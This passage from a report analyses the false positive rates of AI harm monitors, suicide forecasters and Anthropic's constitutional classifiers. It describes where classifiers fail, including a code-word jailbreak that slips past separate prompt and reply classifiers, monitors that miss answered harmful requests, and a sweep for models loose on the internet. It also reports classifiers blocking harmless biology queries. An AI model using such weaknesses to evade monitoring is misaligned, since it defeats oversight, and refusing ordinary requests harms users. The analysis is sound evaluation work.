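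Results on ordinary benchmarks are equally uneven. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built a monitor called HERALD that reads a language model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt. It measures how steadily the activations move from layer to layer in a direction associated with harm. The researchers tested it with four language models on seven benchmarks of harmless prompts. HERALD flagged none of the school maths problems in GSM8k or the programming tasks in Codex, but it flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of the general instructions in Alpaca, depending on the model.

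The paper describes this as false positives on fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts. This average weights every benchmark equally, so adding another set of maths problems would lower it without improving the monitor. For a chatbot whose users mostly make general requests, the better guide is probably the Alpaca figure, which is about three to four times the average. Mohammad and Bayazıt give only percentages, not the number of prompts. Even the 0% on GSM8k would show a rate below 0.008% only if the benchmark had about 37,500 problems.

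### Measuring on real traffic

No benchmark has the same mix of harmless conversations as a real service, which is why Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic. This takes less reading than the sample sizes above suggest. Only an alert can be a false positive, so a company can run the monitor on everything and have people read just the alerts:

false positive rate ≈ alerts × (1 − precision) / conversations screened

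The formula is approximate because it counts the few harmful conversations as harmless. At a false positive rate of 0.008%, the chatbot monitor raises 80 true and 80 false alerts a day. The company could estimate the rate by reading one day's alerts, with a 95% interval of about 0.006% to 0.010%. If there are too many alerts to read, it can read a random sample instead.

Labelling mistakes also distort the measured rate less here. If the reviewers wrongly labelled 8 of the 80 true alerts as false, the measured rate would rise from 0.008% to 0.0088%, whereas in the test set of 37,500 a labelling error of 0.1% raised it tenfold. The company can run the monitor at first without acting on its alerts.

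Such a measurement soon goes out of date. New releases of Tuteliq Detect came out almost daily during Tuzhykov's study. The release after the one in his main tests used the same model with different software around it, and it flagged 2.4% of harmless cases, up from 1.6%. He had also started including where each conversation took place, but flags rose at least as much on cases without this information, so he attributes most of the increase to the new software. Even when he ran all the cases three times on the same release, 3.2% of them got a different decision at least once.

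### Scores that hide false alarms

Developers often sum up a monitor's performance in a single score, but the most common scores give little information about false alarms when harm is rare. The table below shows how one detector would score at lower base rates, assuming it keeps the recall (89.1%) and false positive rate (1.7%) that Tuzhykov measured for bullying in English.

| Measure | About half of cases harmful (the test) | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
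|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 98% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Alerts per true case | 1.02 | 2.9 | about 190 |

Accuracy rises as the alerts get worse, since true negatives make up most of it.

F1, the score that Srivastav and colleagues used, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It falls as harm becomes rarer, but researchers usually publish only its value on a test set where harm is common. HERALD's main result is an F1 of 89.3 out of 100, averaged over eight benchmarks. Mohammad and Bayazıt also average the F1 for harmful cases with the F1 for harmless cases, to allow for the imbalance between them. When harm is rare, the F1 for harmless cases stays close to 1 for almost any monitor. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the bullying detector would still score 0.50 on this average,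 with 190 alerts for every true case.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This area does not depend on the base rate, but it covers all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and a monitor for rare harm can only use the very lowest of them.

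The area under the ROC curve can be misleading here, as two hypothetical monitors show. The first scores 1% of harmless conversations above every harmful one and the other 99% below. Its area is 0.99, but it can't catch any harmful conversations without also flagging that 1%, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 its precision can't exceed 1%. The second scores 80% of harmful conversations above every harmless one and the rest no better than chance. Its area is only 0.90, but it can catch 80% of harmful conversations with no false alerts.

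For gambling harm, Tuzhykov found an area of 1.000, with a confidence interval of 1.000 to 1.000. He calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the same cases, which cannot produce an error that those cases do not contain. The interval therefore does not show that the false positive rate could be 3.2%. Despite its perfect area, the detector missed 14.4% of harmful gambling cases, because the service did not recommend action on some harmful cases that scored above every harmless one.

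A better measure is recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches when it flags 0.01% of harmless ones. This requires a test with many harmless cases. With only 115, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.9%, which is the lowest rate above zero that the test can show.

A precision-recall curve shows the precision available at each level of recall, but the developer has to draw it for the expected base rate. If a test has 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless cases, and 1 in 10,000 real conversations is harmful, each harmless case should count about 100 times. The number of alerts per true case is probably the clearest figure for the people who plan the reviewers' work. It should be reported with the recall, because a monitor that flags only the most blatant cases will produce few alerts per true case but miss most of the harm.

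### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, along with a model card, which describes the model and how it performed in tests. The classifier looks for visual signs of abuse, so unlike hash-matching, it can also find new images, including AI-generated ones. It gives each image a score that helps reviewers decide what to look at first, and OpenAI says people must still check the results.

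The published figures come from two kinds of test. In early testing with partners, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than an existing tool but found the same number of abusive ones, and its flags were twice as likely to be right, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). In a test on production images, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*.

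A precision of 72% would be remarkable if abusive images were rare in that traffic. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 images and a recall of 80% (both invented figures), it would mean a false positive rate of about 0.003%. The same classifier's precision would fall to about 20% on a platform where abuse is ten times rarer and the harmless images are similar, and rise to 96% where abuse is ten times more common. The comparison with the older tool is more likely to hold on other platforms, because the base rate is the same for both tools.

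Press accounts disagree about what the 48% reduction refers to. El Observador and The Indian Express report 48% fewer flagged images overall, and Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* likewise describes a 48% cut in the number of images that need review. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* instead reports 48% fewer false flags.

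The other figures suggest that the 48% reduction applies to all flags, not only false ones. A tool that finds the same number of abusive images with 48% fewer flags has 1/0.52, or 1.9, times the precision, which fits "twice as likely". If its precision is 72%, the older tool's was about 37%, and false flags have fallen by 77%. If only false flags had fallen by 48%, the older tool's precision would have been 57%, and the new tool's flags would be just 1.3 times as likely to be right. The last two calculations assume that the 72% also holds for the images in the comparison. If nearly all flags in the partners' tests were false, the two readings would give almost the same result.

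Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) conclude in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that publishing the card advances child safety because it gives users, for the first time, the information they need to get the most out of such a system and improve it. Until now, they write, platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, published earlier, argues that developers in this market have little incentive to publish rigorous tests because they have few competitors and customers find it costly to switch. Possessing the images is also illegal, so outsiders can hardly build their own test set and mostly have to trust the developer's figures.

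### Estimating the cases a monitor misses

To estimate a monitor's recall in real use, a company has to look for harm among the cases that the monitor did not flag. If a classifier finds "the same number" of abusive images as an older tool, its recall is still unknown, because both tools may miss the same images.

The chatbot monitor catches 80 harmful conversations a day and misses 20, which are among the 989,921 it doesn't flag. If people read 8,000 of the unflagged conversations at random, they will probably find nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.0375% of the unflagged conversations could still be harmful, or about 370 a day. The company could say only that recall is at least 18%. To show that recall is at least 50%, people would have to read about 37,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm in any of them.

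Sampling by score helps here as well, because many of the missed cases probably lie just below the threshold. Suppose 15 of the 20 are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. If people read a random 2,000 of those, they will find about three, which gives an estimate of 15 for the whole group. The other five have low scores and are just as hard to find as before.

Another approach starts from harmful cases found without the monitor, for example through user reports. If the monitor had already flagged 20 of 25 such cases, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 91%. This works only if the reported cases are about as easy to detect as the rest. Users may mostly report blatant harm, which would make the estimate too high.

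Developers can also test recall on invented cases, but the result depends heavily on which cases they invent. Tuzhykov found that Tuteliq Detect caught 95% of messages written from the perpetrator's side but only 64% of third-party reports of harm in progress, though he did not use the settings that the service offers for such reports. Recall also varied with the model that wrote the cases. It was 94% for Claude and 90% for Gemini, which together wrote nearly all the cases, but 68% on the 28 harmful cases written by Alibaba's Qwen. With so few cases, the 68% is very uncertain, but it suggests that the overall figure may overstate recall on messages written by people.

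### When reviewers disagree

Precision in real use depends on reviewers' judgments, and reviewers make mistakes:

measured precision = share of true alerts confirmed × precision + share of false alerts confirmed × (1 − precision)

Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of true alerts and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. In the chatbot example with a false positive rate of 1%, they would confirm 76 of the 80 true alerts and about 500 of the 9,999 false ones, so the measured precision would be 5.7%, about seven times the true precision. If every alert were true, the measured precision would be only 95%. Reviewer errors distort the measurement less between these extremes. With these reviewers, OpenAI's measured precision of 72% would correspond to a true precision of about 74%.

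Reviewers' error rates are often unknown because there is no definitive answer to check their judgments against. A company can have two people judge each alert independently and report how often they agree, although both may make the same mistakes. Reviewers may also be more likely to judge a conversation harmful if they know the monitor flagged it. The company can test for this by mixing in some unflagged conversations without telling reviewers which they are.

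Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. Tuzhykov counted a victim's account as harmful if the abuse was still going on, since a moderator could step in, and as harmless if it was over. He reports accounts of current abuse separately, so readers who would label them differently can recalculate the results. He was the only human annotator. After his review, the OpenAI model that checked his labels still disagreed with 76 of them, or 3.3% of all cases, while the service had flagged only 1.6% of the harmless cases. He had also removed 22 cases as too ambiguous to label. A company that measures precision on its own traffic will meet such cases too, and its reviewers will have to label them harmful or harmless.

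## Does predicting harm before it happens cause more false alarms than detecting it?

A forecaster, which is a monitor that predicts harm before it happens, usually raises more false alarms than a monitor that detects harm that has already occurred, because it has less evidence. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, measured the difference with BART, a small language model, on discussions between Wikipedia editors. Half of the discussions ended in a personal attack. Given the full discussions, BART classified 95.5% correctly. When the researchers hid the last comment and trained BART to predict whether it would be an attack, accuracy fell to 65.4%, where guessing would have scored 50%. The false positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose from about 6% to about 40%.

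The gap was smaller on Reddit discussions, where accuracy fell from 92.7% to 84.2%. But the civil discussions in that set all ended with a reply that changed someone's mind, so they were probably unusually friendly from the start. Accuracy also depends on the amount of text available. With only the first two comments of the Wikipedia discussions, BART's accuracy was 55.6%.

Better models cannot eliminate all the extra false alarms that come from predicting harm instead of detecting it. Suppose 1,000 people write the same despairing message and 10 of them later attempt suicide (invented figures). A monitor that detects despair would be correct to flag all 1,000. A model that predicts suicide attempts from this message alone has to flag everyone or no one, and if it flags everyone, 990 of its alerts are false. It would need more information about each person to predict more accurately.

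Some harm also comes without warning. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) examined 198 discussions on the programming site GitHub that had turned toxic and found no earlier sign of trouble in 34 of them. A forecaster that caught all the others would have a recall of 83%.

The timing of the harm is also unknown in forecasting, which researchers call the unknown horizon. After every message, a forecaster must either raise an alert or wait, and there may not be another message before the harm occurs. An alert raised well before the event leaves time to step in but is based on little evidence. In the GitHub discussions that showed warning signs, the median gap between the first sign and the first toxic comment was three comments, but in a quarter of them more than a week passed, so no fixed waiting time would suit them all.

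### How false alarms add up

A monitor that detects harm can read a finished conversation once. A forecaster has to decide again after each message, and each decision is another chance of a false alarm. If the false positive rate per message is p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of n messages is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a forecaster wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 3.0% over 30 messages and 26% over 300. The chatbot example requires a false alarm rate of about 0.008% per conversation, so with 30 messages in each, the forecaster could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless message in 375,000.

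The forecaster also gets repeated chances to flag a harmful conversation, so recall rises too, but it can't exceed 100%. Suppose a forecaster flags 20% of the messages in harmful conversations and 0.1% of those in harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 200 per message. Over 30 independent messages, recall reaches 99.9% and the false positive rate reaches 3.0%, so the likelihood ratio for the whole conversation is only about 34.

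In practice the errors are correlated, because the forecaster rereads the same earlier messages each time and the user's style and subject seldom change much. Suppose conversations have 30 messages and the false alarm rate per message is 0.1%. If a wrongly flagged conversation receives five false flags on average, the false alarm rate per conversation is 30 × 0.1% / 5, or 0.6%. If the same 1 in 1,000 conversations set off the forecaster at every message, the rate per conversation is only 0.1%. A developer has to run the forecaster on whole conversations to measure this rate, because it can't be calculated from the rate per message alone.

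### Forecasting personal attacks

Researchers have studied this problem most directly in online arguments. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) uses about 20,000 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Half of the discussions ended with a comment that moderators removed as rude or hostile. The forecaster reads one comment at a time and can raise an alert after each. An alert at any point in a civil discussion counts as a false alarm, so the published rates already include the way the chance of a false alarm builds up over repeated decisions.

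Kim and colleagues first compared people with the best existing forecaster, a version of Google's Gemma 2 model trained for the task. Nine student volunteers played a game in which they uncovered a discussion one comment at a time and could stop at any time to predict an attack. After each discussion, they learned whether they had been right. The two main rounds used the same 84 discussions, but nobody saw the same one twice. In the second round, the volunteers' false positive rate was 15.6%, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same discussions. They were about as accurate as the model overall but caught only 55.6% of the attacks.

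Each round had 90 predictions, half of them on civil discussions, so 15.6% is 7 false alarms out of 45. The true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 29%. That range is still below the model's rate, but the model's rate comes from the same small sample. The volunteers also improved with practice, as their false positive rate fell from 24.4% in the first round to 15.6% and their recall rose.

Kim and colleagues think people do better because they sense when an argument is about to cool down. As evidence, they report that the model's estimate of the risk of an attack fell right after 61% of the model's alerts, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alerts. Some of this difference would arise even without such a sense, because the model raises an alert when its estimate is high, and an estimate that is high partly by chance tends to fall at the next reading. The volunteers didn't time their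 alerts by the model's estimate, so it is less likely to fall right after them.

One useful method simulates replies to a discussion before raising an alert. When the estimated risk of an attack passes the threshold, a second language model writes ten possible next replies, and the forecaster scores the discussion again with each one added. If at least eight of the ten bring the risk back below the threshold, the system waits for the next real comment. Otherwise it raises the alert. In one discussion about whether people should call Leonardo DiCaprio's dating habits creepy, a pointed question raised the estimated risk to 0.65. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited, and the discussion stayed civil. In another discussion, nine of the ten were also calm, but the real reply was sarcastic. The estimate didn't pass the threshold again before the attack, so the system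 missed it.

Across the full test set, this method reduced the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7%, while recall fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Accuracy stayed at 70.9%. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to reach the same false positive rate without simulated replies, recall was 66.8%, so the simulation gained 1.6 percentage points of recall. On Wikipedia discussions, a higher threshold worked better than the simulation. Those discussions contain no rude comments before the last one, so they have few heated moments that could cool down.

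In most forums, far fewer than half of discussions end in an attack. If 1% did, precision would be about 2.2% without the simulation and 2.5% with it. For every 10,000 discussions, the simulation would prevent about 750 false alarms but leave about 2,640, and it would miss eight more attacks. The forecaster could probably do better than this, since its designers chose the threshold for accuracy on a set where half the discussions ended in an attack. A forum where attacks are rare would use a higher threshold and accept lower recall.

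Other forecasters do no better. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 of them on the same forum and found false positive rates from 33.2% to 55.5%. None was more than 71.0% accurate. They also measured whether a forecaster lowers its estimate after a first alarm. By the end of the discussion, Gemma 2 had correctly withdrawn an alarm in 8.4% of all test discussions and wrongly withdrawn one in another 6.6%, which did end in an attack.

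Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested a system that simulated five continuations of a discussion, classified each, and went with the majority. With Mistral 7B, an open language model, the false positive rate on Wikipedia discussions fell from about 55% to 37%. But the system made a single prediction just before the last comment, so the study didn't test the timing of alerts. Kim and colleagues tested a similar majority vote after every comment on the Reddit data, and the false positive rate rose slightly, to 36.9%. The data and models differ, but the results suggest that a method that works well when the timing of the harm is known can fail when it isn't.

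The table shows what these rates would mean if 1% of discussions ended in an attack. The false positive rates for Zhang and colleagues are calculated from their precision and recall.

| System | Discussions | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, attack visible | Wikipedia | 96.9% | 6% | 14% | Zhang and colleagues |
| BART, attack hidden | Wikipedia | 70.5% | 40% | 1.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
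| Mistral 7B with five continuations | Wikipedia | 79.5% | 37% | 2.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CRAFT, a forecaster from 2019 | Reddit | 81.1% | 55.5% | 1.5% | Tran and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 | Reddit | 76.1% | 34.3% | 2.2% | Kim and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 with ten simulated replies | Reddit | 68.4% | 26.7% | 2.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| Volunteers, second round | Reddit | 55.6% | 15.6% | 3.5% | Kim and colleagues |

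Imran and colleagues report much better results on GitHub, with an F1 of 0.90 on their own data and up to 0.80 on discussions that other researchers collected. But they excluded the 34 cases without warning signs from their own data, and 43% of the remaining discussions were toxic.

### Predicting suicide and violence

Medical researchers have tried to predict which patients will die by suicide, usually from health records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed these models while several large American health systems were developing them. Most models had a precision of about 1% for suicide deaths, according to *Suicide Prediction Modeling*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center.

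Later models have not done much better. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the models caught 45% of suicides with a false positive rate of about 5%. The pooled likelihood ratio was 9.9, and precision was 6% at a base rate of 0.7% of patients a year. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

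With a likelihood ratio of 10, precision depends almost entirely on how common the outcome is in the group being assessed. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, 0.1% of flags would be right. Among people who have left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 17% would be right for suicide and 66% for further self-harm. A fairly weak forecaster can therefore have high precision. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a study that combined health records with patient surveys, the models identified two thirds of the patients who attempted suicide within a month. Their precision was about 30%, only a little more than twice the rate of attempts among all patients in the sample.

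Shortening the time window raises the share of false alarms for the same reason. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* reports that, among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days but only 0.19% within seven days. The model caught a similar share of all suicides in each window, 45% over 180 days and 41% over seven. But far fewer people die in one week than in six months, and a patient who dies on the eighth day counts as a false alarm in the seven-day test. A hospital or chatbot company that wants to intervene in time still needs the short window most.

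Violence poses the same difficulty. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, mention OxMIV, a model that estimates the risk of violence among people with a first episode of psychosis. A clinic uses it on a small group of patients it already knows, whereas a chatbot company starts with all its users. If 1 user in 100,000 were going to commit serious violence (an invented figure), then of the users flagged by a forecaster with a likelihood ratio of 10, roughly 1 in 10,000 would go on to do so.

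### Is a forecast with low precision useless?

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the suicide models are too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets treatment. Most people flagged as high risk never attempt suicide, so hospitals would give intensive treatment mostly to the wrong patients. The models also rate more than half of those who later harm themselves or die as low risk, which could falsely reassure staff. Spittal and colleagues would instead assess the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare.

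Seyedsalehi and Fazel had argued a year earlier that the precision a hospital needs depends on what it does after a flag, and that a telephone call can be worthwhile even if most of the people called were never in danger. Fazel helped develop several of the models they defend. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care by Ross and colleagues, which assumed a false positive rate of 5%. It found that safety planning with telephone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide, or if at least 0.07% died by suicide. The thresholds for cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, were 1.7% and 0.2%.

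At least one model seems to meet these standards. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* tested a model on American health records. Among primary care visits by people with a mental health diagnosis, 2.5% of those in the top 5% of risk scores were followed by a suicide attempt, which is above the requirement even for therapy. These patients are at higher risk than primary care patients in general, so the comparison somewhat favors the model.

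For visits to mental health specialists in the same study, raising the cut-off from the top 5% to the top 1% of scores increased precision for suicide attempts from 5.4% to 10.4% but reduced recall from 44% to 17%. For suicide deaths, precision rose from 0.26% to 0.62%, so more than 99% of the flags were still false.

Low precision therefore limits how a hospital or company can respond to a forecast, but doesn't make the forecast useless. If 0.26% of flagged patients will die, a phone call may be reasonable, while forced admission or a report to the police would be very hard to justify. The stronger objection from Spittal and colleagues is that a hospital can help everyone in a high-risk group without ranking them. A chatbot company can do this only with cheap measures, such as showing a helpline number to everyone who mentions suicide, because it can't have a counsellor call them all.

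Part of the disagreement comes from treating a forecast as a yes or no. Seyedsalehi and Fazel prefer models that give each patient a probability, and they say researchers have largely neglected calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event then occurs. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 2% risk and 20 of them die, its forecasts were accurate, but counting every forecast as a yes would produce 980 false alarms. In 2024, however, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no trial that had tested whether using any suicide prediction model improved patients' outcomes, and the case for even the low-cost responses still depends on economic models.

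### When a forecast changes the outcome

Acting on a forecast makes it hard to know whether the forecast was right. Suppose a forecaster flags 1,000 users, 100 of whom would come to harm if nobody stepped in, and misses another 100 who would. Its precision is 10% and its recall is 50%. If the company contacts everyone flagged and prevents half of the harm, only 50 of the flagged users come to harm, so measured precision falls to 5% and measured recall to 33%. If the help worked every time, every alert would look false. Retraining the forecaster on these results would train it to classify the most dangerous conversations as harmless.

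A warning can also make a false alarm look correct. It might annoy the people in an argument and provoke the attack it predicted, or moderators might watch a flagged discussion more closely and remove a comment they would otherwise have let stand. Studies of old health records can also miscount false alarms, since some of the patients they count as false alarms may have survived because a doctor noticed the danger and treated them.

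The most direct remedy is to withhold some alerts. A company can run a new forecaster silently before anyone acts on its alerts, or later hold back a random 10% of them. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 alerts would go unanswered and about 10 of those users would come to harm, so the company could estimate precision at between roughly 6% and 17%. But it could have prevented about five of those harms. Withholding alerts may be acceptable for rude comments on a forum, but it is very hard to defend for suicide unless there is real doubt that the response helps. Even a silent trial leaves the company with a list of people it believes to be in danger.

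Randomising the threshold limits the harm from withholding help. The company might draw a threshold for each user at random between 0.80 and 0.90, so that it acts on some users who score 0.85 and not on others. Comparing users with the same score shows how many come to harm without help and how much harm the help prevents. Users who score above 0.90 always get a response. Leaving some users between 0.80 and 0.90 without help is easier to justify because the company is least sure whether to act on them, but it learns little about users with the highest scores.

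A third option is to have some hospitals or regions use the forecaster while others continue their usual care, then compare the total harm in each group instead of scoring single alerts. Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend trials of this kind, ideally with groups assigned at random. Such a trial is easier to justify because the comparison group keeps its usual care, though researchers may have to stop early if the forecaster clearly saves lives. The trials also have to be very large. To detect a 20% fall in a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000, researchers would need about 350,000 people in each group, and more if they assigned whole hospitals instead of individuals.

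Chatbot companies have enough users for this, but they rarely learn what happens to those users. Linking conversations to health or police records would be a serious intrusion, especially on users the forecaster never flagged. Reviewers can judge whether a conversation shows signs of danger, but that measures detection. An alert may correctly indicate that someone is in despair even if that person never attempts suicide.

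When the possible harm is severe, a company can randomly assign flagged users to one of two kinds of help, such as a message with a helpline number or a call from a counsellor, so that none of them goes without a response. The company learns which response works better, but not how many of the users would have come to harm without either.

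## What lowers the false positive rate without losing the real cases?

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but the monitor then misses more harmful conversations. A monitor that better separates harmful from harmless conversations can reduce both errors. A developer who reports fewer false alarms may have improved the monitor or only raised the threshold, and comparing recall at the same false positive rate shows which. Kim and colleagues used this comparison to test simulated replies against a higher threshold.

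### Moving the threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted more false positives in order to miss less harm. Its classifiers block some harmless requests as a "safety margin" around harmful ones, and Anthropic made this margin larger than for earlier models. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. It expected many false positives but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, guessed that something like 5% of a user's ordinary queries trigger the safeguards. At that rate, if 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most 0.2% of the flagged queries would be harmful.

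Raising the threshold can lower recall a lot for little gain in precision. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from a second collection, so the paper raised them to get back to 1%. In one set of 344 harmful requests, the number missed by gpt-oss-safeguard, an open monitor from OpenAI, then rose from 162 to 270, which cut its recall from 53% to 22%. The odds that an alert is true would be between 0.8 and 1.5 times what they were before, so precision might even fall.

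A model's own refusals are a useful benchmark for a monitor, because they also catch some harmful prompts and block some harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares refusals with Latent Guard, a monitor that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers set Latent Guard's threshold so that its false positive rate matched that of the refusals, since a looser threshold alone could have made it look better. It caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did in 13 of the models when it read the activations at one point in the prompt, and more in 12 when it read them at a later point.

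### Cascades

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything, and a stronger one checks only what the first flags. Suppose the first monitor in the chatbot example has a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 1,000,000 conversations, it flags 94 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The second monitor keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, which leaves about 85 true and 100 false alerts. Precision rises from 0.9% after the first stage to 46% after the second. The two likelihood ratios multiply to 94 × 90, or 8,460, which is not far below the 9,999 needed for half the alerts to be true.

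The second, stronger monitor reads only about 1% of the traffic. If it costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first, the cascade costs about twice as much as running the first monitor alone and a fiftieth as much as running the second on everything. This makes a large, slow model affordable as the second stage.

The cascade also lowers recall, because the first stage misses 6 harmful conversations and the second dismisses about 9 more. The second stage can't recover the 6, however good it is, because the first stage never passes them on. A developer can loosen the first stage, say to a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%. The strong monitor then has to process five times as much text, and the cascade catches three or four more harmful conversations a day. If the second stage still passed 1% of the false alerts, about 500 would remain and precision would fall to 15%. The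 extra false alerts are probably easier to dismiss, though, since the first stage gave them lower scores.

The 46% precision assumes that the second monitor passes only 1% of the first monitor's false alerts. Two monitors trained on similar examples may both make the same mistake, such as flagging a murder scene in a novel. If the second monitor passes 20% of the false alerts, about 2,000 remain alongside the 85 true ones, and precision is only 4%. This can happen even if the second monitor flags just 1% of ordinary harmless conversations. Its developer therefore has to test it on the first monitor's false alerts, because a test on random harmless conversations would greatly underestimate how many of those alerts it passes.

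Different monitors can miss the same cases, as well as raise the same false alarms. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that every monitor caught requests the model refused more often than requests it answered. The ratio of the two catch rates was 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 1.4 for WildGuard, another open monitor. Such a monitor scores better on a general set of harmful requests than on the ones that matter most, which are those the model helped with.

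Giving the two stages different material can make their errors overlap less. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with language models. The probes are simple classifiers that read the activations of the model in the conversation, while the language models read the text in the second stage. A probe adds very little computation because the model produces these activations anyway. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the general idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and rejected nearly everything that was not the object.

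A cascade may be the only practical option for very large searches. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic used a two-stage sweep to search the transcripts for models that had reached the open internet. A single stage with a false positive rate of 0.01% would have produced about 48,000 false alerts across the 481 million transcripts.

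Adding monitors raises the false positive rate if any one of them can trigger an alert. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested four monitors that screen prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. The most effective single monitor cut the success rate of attacks by 79.9% and the model's usefulness by 9.6%. All four together cut them by 95.4% and 11.5%. The losses of usefulness from each monitor on its own add up to 26%, so the monitors probably block many of the same harmless prompts. That overlap helps when any monitor can block a prompt, because it keeps the total number of false blocks down. In a cascade, where an alert is raised only if every stage flags the prompt, the same overlap would let false alerts through.

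### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on a cascade in commercial use. Its constitutional classifiers can block a conversation in progress, so a false positive means a refused request rather than an extra case for a reviewer. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a document that defines allowed and forbidden content.

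The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that surveys how AI companies screen traffic, summarises the results. On 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real traffic on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a service with 1,000,000 requests a day would refuse 3,800 more of them. The classifiers also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on how much text each would read and write in a sample of 1,000 real exchanges.

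Separate classifiers for prompts and replies could miss harmful exchanges that used code words. A user could agree with the model to call the ingredients of a chemical weapon "food flavourings", for instance, and the reply would look harmless without the prompt. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests by people trying to break the system.

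*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) then turned the system into a cascade, with a probe as the first stage and a small language model as the second. The paper compared systems that were all set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the cascade withstood attacks better than the small model alone and used a hundredth of the computation. This is a real improvement, since the refusal rate was the same.

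A cascade can outperform its own second stage, probably because each stage can use a lower threshold, and so catch more attacks, when both must flag an exchange to raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, each stage could flag 3.2% of harmless exchanges and the pair would still flag only 0.1%. The gain shrinks as the errors overlap more.

The classifiers now refuse far fewer harmless requests than in 2025. *Exstill* reports that they refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and that Anthropic estimates they add roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The refusal rate is less than a seventh of the earlier increase, though the traffic and the models differ. That rate is still high for a rare harm. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, only one refusal in six would be correct even if the classifiers caught every harmful request, and requests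 for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer.

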